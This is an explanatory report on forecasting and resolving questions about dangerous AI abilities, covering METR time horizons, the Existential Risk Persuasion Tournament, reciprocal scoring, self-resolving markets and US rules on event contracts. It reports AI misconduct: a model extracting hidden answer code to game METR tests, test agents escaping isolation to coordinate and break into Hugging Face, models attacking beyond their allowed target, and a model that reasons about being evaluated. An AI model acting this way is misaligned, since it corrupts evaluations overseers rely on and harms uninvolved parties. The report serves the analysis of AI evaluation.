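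### Measuring ability in hours

A percentage score can't go above 100, which makes it a poor basis for forecasts that run for years. METR's time horizon has no such limit because it is measured in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability.

METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is:

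P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If k is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds at 3-hour tasks 80% of the time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take people, and models usually finish much sooner, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people doing the tasks are new to them, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen.

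Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people read too much into the measure, because a 50% success rate is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability. This is a good objection if the question is whether AI can replace an engineer, but it is weaker for cyber attacks, because an attacker may need only one success. Trying again doesn't always help, though. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so an attacker who fails might do better to look for a different target.

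Another criticism, which Witkin makes in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. This matters more for attacks than for office work, because someone breaking into a guarded network faces an opponent and a programmer often doesn't.

### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

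Five tasks are too few to measure a strong model. If a model has an even chance of solving each one, it will solve four or five of them 19% of the time, and its horizon will look much longer than it is. METR has the model attempt each task six times, but this helps less than adding tasks would, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it every time.

The estimates were already very uncertain by February. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little basis for setting an upper limit. In May METR added Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

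AISI ran into the same problem with a separate set of short hacking tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six tasks that take experts longest in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A forecast of AISI's horizon is therefore about a model limited to one-fortieth of the tokens that AISI allows in its simulated networks.

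When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The test result depends on how the scorer counts these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
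| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend for its view that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a forecasting question about useful work, since an employer wants the program written, not a way around the check. It is harder to justify for a question about hacking, because a model that exploits a weakness in the test software to get hidden information has shown some of the relevant skill. The same attempt could reasonably count as a failure in one question and a success in another.

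METR is independent of OpenAI, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. The answer to a question that names METR as its source may therefore still depend on the developer's consent.

### Will the horizon exceed 20 hours?

Manifold's market on AI in 2026 includes the option "The METR time horizon will exceed 20 hours", at a 50% success rate. Its price was 89% in a copy from April and 96% in one from 16 June. The market has 248 traders and a volume of 62,000 units of play money across all its options, which makes it far busier than the ones on bioweapons.

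When the June copy was made, METR's highest figure was "at least 16 hours", which left open whether the horizon had reached 20 hours. The GPT-5.6 Sol results came out ten days later. They point to NO under METR's usual rule and to YES under either alternative. The ranges around the estimates add more uncertainty. Treated as rough probabilities, on a scale where every doubling counts the same, they give about a 20% chance that the true horizon is above 20 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate, and more than 90% for the 71-hour estimate.

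Errors in the human working times could also move a result across the 20-hour line. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce a published horizon of 25 hours to 17.5. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A question about how fast horizons grow would therefore have a firmer answer than one about whether they have passed 20 hours.

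METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is METR's 50% figure, it is about 40 hours, twice what the option requires.

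The natural ruling is then YES. The creator said in June that they planned to settle the market's questions around 1 January 2027, and the June copy shows no ruling on this one. The option refers to METR's time horizon, not to a fixed set of tasks, so a trader would have only a weak objection if they argued that METR changed the test during the year, as OpenAI changed its rating scale during the AI 2025 survey.

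The outcome still depended on whether METR could write and run longer tasks. METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, and a September copy of its results page gave none for several leading models, including GPT-5.5. Without the new tasks, the creator would have had to decide whether a number that METR calls unreliable was good enough.

A YES would also be weak evidence of how well AI does ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete, without help, 46% of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Staff needed these tasks done, and the task length at which agents succeed half the time is probably below four hours, around a tenth of METR's working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts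 based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR's new tasks give this argument some support. Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Hacking is probably closer to METR's original tasks than to open-ended research, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked. So the gap between performance on tests and in the real world may be smaller for cyber attacks, at least against targets that nobody is monitoring.

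### Agents that left the test

A simulated attack is harmless only while the agents stay inside the simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

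This event shows, as no simulation could, that AI agents can break into a network even when testers have not removed the obstacles. The target was a working company with its own defences, and it had not agreed to take part.

It provides no success rate, however. AISI can report 6 successes in 10 attempts, but nobody knows how often earlier agents could have attacked real systems and didn't, or tried and failed. One break-in also doesn't show that agents could get into a power grid, or that an untrained criminal could pick a target and direct agents to it.

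Even the date is open to dispute. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Suppose a question had asked whether an AI system would break into a real company by 18 July. The answer is YES if the date of the attack counts, but on 18 July the public didn't yet know who or what was responsible for the break-in. If OpenAI had kept poor records or stayed silent, the question might have permanently resolved NO.

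None of the cyber questions described so far provides for an attack that nobody ordered. Carlini's question is about AI that helps non-experts, and no non-expert was using these agents. The Metaculus questions on OpenAI's cyber ratings depend on a statement from the company, which did not call a model Critical until September. The closest fit is the option in Mowshowitz's market about finding and demonstrating attacks on hardened targets without human intervention. People had set up the test, but they had not sent the agents to Hugging Face, so he could reasonably decide that the attack happened without human intervention. He would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. The incident might not change the winner, because the evidence about Mythos Preview came three months earlier.

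OpenAI has since based a test on the incident. OpenAI's paper *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A forecaster should be careful with that zero. No failures in 100 trials, for example, would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the July test involved more than a thousand agents. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In June, METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in, and warned that later models with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to avoid detection.

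## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: scoring forecasts that cannot be settled

Testers can estimate how often a simulated break-in succeeds by repeating it, but they cannot do this for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. People who forecast the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 may not live to learn whether it happened, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a contest on such questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded people for predicting one another's answers when the dates were most distant.

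The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that wrote down the best arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. They could win prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either group towards the other.

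### Pathogen questions with and without reasons

Fourteen of the questions were about biological risk. Participants had to answer three of these and could choose among the other eleven, according to Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute. The questions included whether terrorists or governments would kill 100,000 people with a biological weapon, how many countries would have weapons programmes, and whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population within five years.

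Investigators often can't establish where an outbreak began, so the question on laboratory leaks allows fractions of a leak. For every outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people, a panel of experts will estimate the probability that it came from a laboratory, and that probability will be added to the total. Two outbreaks with estimates of 30% and 60% would count as 0.9 leaks. The question then doesn't have to be annulled when an origin is uncertain, and the panel doesn't have to decide yes or no. The same rule could work for a question about whether AI had helped an attacker.

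The institute left the worst outcomes out of the main tournament because of concerns about information hazards. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results, notes that these concerns came from the funders. The institute used only the surveys before and after the tournament to ask about pathogens that would kill at least 10% of humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and participants gave numbers but no written reasons.

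Prizes for persuasion made that concern more serious than it would be in an ordinary survey. A convincing argument that a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity would probably be specific, and the tournament would have rewarded people for sharing it with their team. But teams still wrote reasons for their forecasts about pathogens that kill 1% of humanity, and discussed how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus. An idea for killing 1% could be just as useful to someone who hopes to kill 10%.

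Without written reasons, nobody can explain the biggest disagreement in the biology results. After the tournament, the biological-risk experts put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific dangers such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one group may not have connected its overall estimate to its specific ones, or that the experts were thinking of a danger the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. A few sentences of explanation from each expert might have settled this. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about extinction from AI, at 3% and 0.38%, but readers can examine both sides' arguments on that question.

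The expert figure is also weakly supported. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, eight of them were graduate students, and just seven answered the final survey. The institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried than most people in their field. The institute could have collected their reasons privately and had a trusted reviewer publish the harmless parts, but this would have taken time and left the reviewer with the dangerous parts.

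### Paying people to predict each other

*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that most of the tournament's prize money was for things other than predicting extinction. For questions about dates after 2030, participants could earn a prize through reciprocal scoring, a method that *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed for questions that nobody can answer.

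1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. On a set date, the organiser works out the two medians.
4. Each person receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median.

Suppose two groups estimate the probability that a certain AI model could enable a student without laboratory experience to make an influenza virus. The five members of the first group answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, so their median is 20%. Someone in the second group who answered 25% has an error of (0.25 − 0.20)² = 0.0025, and someone who answered 60% has an error of 0.16. This is the Brier score with the median in place of the outcome. Using the median limits the effect of extreme answers. If the highest answer in the first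 group had been 100% instead of 60%, the median would still have been 20%, and the second group's scores would have been the same.

The argument that people will do honest work under this rule starts with an example. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A careless guess is 0, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If everyone says 0, they all win, and nobody gains by changing their answer. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

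This works only if people who research carefully reach the same answer, which the experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not. It also depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the median rule, which the researchers recommended for real use, one conscientious person isn't enough. If eleven of the twelve people in each group make a quick search and answer 100 million, the median is 100 million whatever Anna does, and they win the prize. Participants have to believe that most of the other group is working hard, which is one reason to choose people with good records.

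A second model in the paper assumes that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If a is the weight that a forecaster gives to the truth and b is the weight of the prize, the best answer is:

Answer = (a × own estimate + b × expected answer of the others) / (a + b)

When everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster expects the others to agree with her on average, so her best answer is her own estimate. But if she believes 40% and expects the others to say 20%, her best answer with a = 1 and b = 3 is 25%. A larger prize encourages forecasters to do more research, but it also gives a forecaster who disagrees with the others more reason to answer closer to their view.

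### How well it worked in experiments

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants. They asked ten questions about what would be true at the end of that month, on topics such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. A random third of the participants could win $100 for accuracy, another third for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest by lottery.

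On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 when the prize was for accuracy, −0.52 when it was for matching the panel, and −0.34 when it depended on luck. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, participants rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.

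The method lost little accuracy on these questions, but they were unusually favourable to it. The deadline was less than four weeks away and participants could look up the current figures, so the obvious answer was probably a good one. Forecasters have no current figure to look up when the question is whether a model could help make a virus.

In August 2020, the researchers had used the method on questions closer to the kind it was meant for. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

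Agreement did not make them accurate. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 American deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Anyone who had predicted 317,000 for 2021 would have been much closer to the truth than their colleagues, but would probably have received one of the worst scores.

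Most participants seem to have answered sincerely. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and their estimates of the difference averaged 15%.

### Shared mistakes, obvious numbers and secrets

The forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial show how a shared mistake would distort scores on a question about dangerous abilities. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would succeed, but only 5.2% did. If nobody had been allowed to run the trial and the organisers had scored forecasters against that median, an answer of 27% would have earned a perfect score, while the nearly correct answer of 5% would have received a squared error of 0.048.

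Scoring one kind of specialist against another can also discourage honesty. The superforecasters' median for the same group of novices was 16%, and the virologists' was 40%. If each group had to predict the other's answers and expected them to be sincere, it would have scored best by giving the other group's median instead of the number it believed.

Forecasters can also agree on an obvious number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people choose when they have to match each other without communicating. This is plausible if forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, but a famous estimate would also let them match and takes far less effort. On extinction from engineered pathogens, for example, they might settle on about 3.3%, the chance the philosopher Toby Ord gave in 2020 for an existential catastrophe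 from that cause by 2120.

Private information is the most serious problem for questions about AI and weapons. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article that few others will have read. She is better off ignoring it if the other group doesn't know about it. Karger and colleagues' answer is to use large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is:

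0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%

A company's confidential test result is much harder to find than an article. If each person has a 0.1% chance of learning it, there is a 95% chance that nobody in the other group of 50 does (0.999⁵⁰). An employee who had seen an alarming result and put the danger at 80% would therefore be paid to give the lower answer she expected from people who hadn't seen it.

The tournament avoided part of this problem by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what other experts and superforecasters would say. Only the second answer affected the reciprocal score, so an insider had no reason to misstate her own forecast. But the prize for that score also gave participants no reason to think carefully about their own forecasts.

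People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but only 0.088% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. For AI experts, the figures were 3% and 0.24%, although their top fifth was just five people. If people with this skill also forecast more accurately, the lower figures deserve more weight. But superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The score may therefore partly measure how well people know their colleagues.

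### The first accuracy results

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by then. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* to show the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

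| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups also erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded forecasters for these shared errors.

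On the settled questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and predicting no change works very well for such questions but fails when a rare event does happen.

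The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, which supports using a group's median when the truth is unavailable. But the median was no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue, so it can be more accurate than most forecasters and still be a poor substitute for an actual outcome.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about extinction. The settled questions are therefore no reason to prefer the experts' 1.01% for pathogens over the superforecasters' 0.012%, or the reverse. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next large batch of questions is due. One of them depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which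 superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%.

### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the two groups with a single group of traders who report one at a time. Each trader has some private information, can see every earlier report, and states a probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final report is used in place of the outcome. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for how far they moved the forecast towards the final report.

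If the previous trader said q, the next one said p and the final report is r, the payment is:

Payment = r × ln(p / q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 0.30 to 0.50 and the final report is 0.60. The payment is 0.6 × 0.51 − 0.4 × 0.34, or about 0.17. If the final report had been 0.20, the trader would have lost about 0.17. The organiser sets the market's average length by choosing the chance that it closes after each report. A 4% chance gives an average of 25 reports. If the last five people get the flat fee, each trader has an 18% chance of being one of them.

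The final trader's report is a reasonable substitute for the truth because she knows what everyone before her reported and has information of her own. But earlier traders might try to mislead her, because two people who agree on 90% score better under this rule than two who agree on 60%. A trader could therefore gain by exaggerating and drawing later traders towards certainty. The flat fee deals with this by ensuring that the final report affects the scores only of people who traded well before it. Several others add independent information in between, so one exaggerated report has little influence on the final one.

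Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough traders in between, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Traders are rational, indifferent to risk, and aware that the others are too.
- They start from the same beliefs about how likely the event is and how the evidence relates to it.
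- Different private information always leads to a different probability.
- Once the true answer is given, one trader's information reveals nothing about another's.
- Everyone knows at least a little, and nobody's information is overwhelming.

The last two assumptions are a poor fit for questions about dangerous abilities, because most forecasters read the same company reports. Suppose traders begin at 10%, and a new system card should double the odds, raising the forecast to 18%. If five traders read it and each treats the earlier traders' forecasts as independent evidence, the odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and the forecast reaches 78%. The final trader would report a similar forecast, so the traders who raised it would be paid for counting one document five times. The fifth assumption also fails when one trader has seen a confidential test and the rest know almost nothing.

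The market also has equilibria in which people don't report honestly. Everyone could repeat the same number and earn nothing, because nobody would improve on the previous report, or everyone could swap the meanings of YES and NO. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these outcomes less plausible. They had not tested the market on real people, however, and call such tests the most important next step.

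The case for an ordinary market that settles at its own last price is weaker. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls it a bubble without any fundamental value. The review describes a market where traders bet on whether scientific experiments would replicate, and the organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications took too long. The prices were right about 75% of the time, but the traders had thought the replication results would decide their payouts, so this is no evidence that such a market works when traders know that only the final price counts.

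Both designs build on older work on peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. In its classic form, the organiser needs to know in advance how one honest person's report should relate to another's. The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require this. Instead, people give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer, and they earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of specialists say that a model is dangerous when the typical prediction was 15%. That answer earns ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69, while the majority answer earns ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19. A minority with real knowledge can therefore do well, unlike under reciprocal scoring. But misconceptions can also be more common than people predicted, and the method then rewards them too. Karger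 and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys, while Srinivasan and colleagues describe tests of peer prediction more broadly as limited and mixed.

### Use on dangerous abilities

Nobody appears to have published a case of one of these methods settling whether an AI model has a dangerous ability. The tournament came closest, because it used reciprocal scoring for questions about catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. Those questions are about events, and an ability can exist for decades without causing one. Members of the institute's LEAP panel similarly predict their own panel's verdict, but on AI progress in general. In its later work on AI and biology, the institute could compare some forecasts with the results of a virology test and a laboratory trial, so it had less need for these methods.

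Reciprocal scoring would remove several of the problems that have spoiled other questions. The organiser can settle a question on a fixed date from two lists of numbers, well within Metaculus' fifteen minutes. A company can't block the answer by staying silent or changing its rating scale. The question also isn't annulled if no study appears, so annulment no longer distorts the price. The organiser could also give both groups the same confidential evidence, under the same secrecy rules, which would stop insiders from being rewarded for ignoring it.

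But the method needs two groups of informed people, and public questions about dangerous abilities rarely attract even one such group. Only one forecaster had answered the Metaculus question about OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings, so there was nobody to score that person against.

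## Real-money markets: banned contracts, perverse incentives and disputed payouts

Real money would probably attract more forecasters to these questions, but it would also give people a reason to influence the answers. In 2003 that worry ended a US government market before anyone traded on it.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In May 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began developing a market on the future of the Middle East. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design it. Traders would have forecast quarterly measures such as military activity, political instability and economic growth for eight countries. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how unstable a country would become if American troops left. An official could then have compared the forecasts with and without a policy, which is why DARPA called the project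 the Policy Analysis Market.

Terrorism was a small part of the plan, and the designers intended to include total Western deaths from terrorism, not individual attacks. However, the project's website showed sample contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the King of Jordan. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan condemned the project as a government betting parlour for terrorism. They found it grotesque to let people profit from deaths, and warned that terrorists could bet on their own attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day.

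The idea had been public for months. *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, a list on Hanson's university website, includes a March 2003 television interview called "Trading war futures".

Hanson replied that the planned bets were limited to tens of dollars, far too little to finance an attack or reward one. Someone who knew an attack was coming could make much more by betting against airline shares. He also pointed out that intelligence agencies already pay informants, some of them unsavoury, for the same kind of information. Hanson called the project a "thwarted experiment" in the subtitle of *The Policy Analysis Market* (2007).

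He also studied the press coverage. Econlib (2005), an economics website, reported that his data confirmed its writer's observation that the daily press was scornful and slower publications were more favourable. This suggests journalists with more time to look at the design disliked it less, although those who chose to return to the story later may have been more sympathetic from the start.

Hanson's best argument is the one about small stakes, but it applies only while the stakes stay small. The senators' objection to the design also had merit, because a contract on total deaths pays more when more people die, even if one attacker can barely change the total.

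### What US law forbids

Seven years later, in 2010, Congress added a "Special Rule" on such bets, which the law calls event contracts, to the Commodity Exchange Act. The rule lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, block an event contract if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, and if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, wanted to stop markets that let people profit from devastating events.

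The CFTC implemented this in 2011 with Rule 40.11, whose wording is stricter. The rule forbids exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" the listed activities, and does not mention the public interest. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC's proposal to rewrite the rule, argues that the agency never treated the text as an automatic ban, because the law gives it a choice. The agency has used its power to prohibit contracts only twice, in 2012 and 2023, both times over elections. A federal judge overturned the 2023 decision, and the agency dropped its appeal in May 2025. It has therefore never had to decide how the ban on terrorism contracts applies to a borderline case.

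Meanwhile the markets grew quickly, with trading on CFTC-registered exchanges exceeding $25 billion in 2025. LexBlog, a legal news site, gives the same figure for March 2026 alone, though it may count more exchanges. The CFTC withdrew an earlier proposal in February 2026. In March its staff reminded exchanges that the agency could block contracts on assassination, war or terrorism, according to the National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026). The agency issued the new proposal in June.

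The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) describes it as a framework for limiting contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. The Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, in February 2027 at the earliest. Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to strike it down, but that measure would have to survive a presidential veto. Most of the public argument has been about sports.

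### A report or an attack

For dangerous AI abilities, the most important part of the June proposal is its definition of "involve". A contract involves an activity if an event within that activity determines the payout. In the CFTC's examples, a contract on whether a politically motivated cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than 24 hours involves terrorism, but one on whether airports introduce stricter screening does not, because a government decision settles it. Similarly, a contract on a murder involves a crime, while one on whether a court convicts a fraudster involves only a lawful judgment.

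By the same reasoning, a contract on whether OpenAI will call a model Critical in cybersecurity is about a company publishing a document, which is lawful. But OpenAI defines its biology threshold by how much a model helps people create biological threats, so under the 2011 rule's wording, a contract on that rating arguably "references" an illegal activity. The same contract could therefore be banned under a literal reading of that rule but fall outside the CFTC's special power under the June test.

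The proposal also covers contracts whose wording leaves the cause open. A contract on whether a president leaves office by a certain date would involve assassination, because that is one way a presidency can end. The exchange could avoid this by listing the ways that count, such as resignation, electoral defeat or natural death. The next table applies these tests to AI. The CFTC has not ruled on any of these contracts.

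| What settles the contract | Probable treatment under the June proposal |
|---|---|
| A developer reports that a model has crossed a danger threshold | Outside the Special Rule |
| A court convicts someone of using AI to make a toxin | Outside |
| Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid | Inside |
| An engineered virus kills 1,000 people | Inside, unless the terms exclude deliberate release |
| Someone publicly proves that AI can help a novice make a dangerous virus | Inside, unless the terms exclude illegal proof |

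The last row is awkward for forecasters, because a question that accepts any convincing evidence would also pay out on a crime.

A contract covered by the Special Rule is illegal only if the CFTC also finds that it harms the public interest. The factors in the June proposal include how much useful information the price provides and how easily people could corrupt the market. Supporters of a bioweapons market would argue that few prices could be more useful. Lincoln, who commented on the rules in 2026, thought contracts that refer directly to specific acts of terrorism should be illegal, but not ones that help people manage real economic risks.

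A contract on a developer's report faces a different legal problem. Exchanges may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and one company decides what its report will contain. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on a film's opening-weekend revenue. Studios that traded on their own films would have had to set up internal barriers, and employees who compiled the revenue figures could not have traded. Congress banned box-office contracts the following month, before any of these had traded. A danger rating would be harder to protect from manipulation than box-office revenue, because an independent firm was to collect the revenue figures, whereas a developer writes its own rating and can choose between "treating as" and "meets".

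The CFTC might also act too late. An exchange can certify that its own contract is legal and list it the next business day. Under the June proposal, the agency has ten days to begin a review and another 90 to reach a decision. It can ask, but not require, the exchange to suspend trading. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra in August 2026, so a contract opened on the day of the first announcement could have paid out long before a review ended.

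Kalshi is registered with the CFTC. Polymarket has a registered American exchange and a larger international one outside these rules. Both companies' AI contracts have mostly been about commercial competition, such as which company will lead a public ranking of chatbots at the end of the month. Neither company appears to have listed a contract on a developer's weapons rating. Polymarket has taken bets on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon by a given date. Under the June test, such a contract would count as involving war unless its terms counted only test explosions.

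### When cheating pays

A bet on a dangerous ability can reward someone for showing that the ability exists, for publishing a secret report, or for inventing one. Whether this is worth doing depends on the size of the bet, the cost of the scheme and the chance of punishment:

Expected profit = N × (r − p) − C − d × F

Here N is the number of one-dollar contracts the schemer buys, p is the price of each, and r is the chance of YES once the scheme is complete. C is the cost of the scheme, d the chance of being caught and F the fine.

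In the table, each contract costs 10 cents. The table compares a thin market, where the schemer can find only 5,000 contracts ($500 worth), with a busier one that limits each trader to 100,000 contracts ($10,000 worth). The laboratory trial is legal and costs $1.9 million, as Active Site's did. The other schemes carry a 10% chance of a $200,000 fine, or $20,000 on average. Apart from the cost of the trial, all the numbers are invented.

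| Scheme | Chance of YES afterwards | Cost | Thin market | Busier market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a laboratory trial | 60% | $1,900,000 | −$1,897,500 | −$1,850,000 |
| Publish a chatbot's dangerous answers | 60% | $1,000 | −$18,500 | +$29,000 |
| Leak a genuine secret report | 95% | $0 | −$15,750 | +$65,000 |
| Forge a report | 15% | $1,000 | −$20,750 | −$16,000 |

Nobody would run a laboratory trial for the winnings from either market. To cover the trial's cost, a trader would need 3.8 million contracts, the most that 38 accounts could hold. If a market grew large enough to pay for such a trial, that might be welcome, since the trial would use a harmless virus and its results would be useful to everyone.

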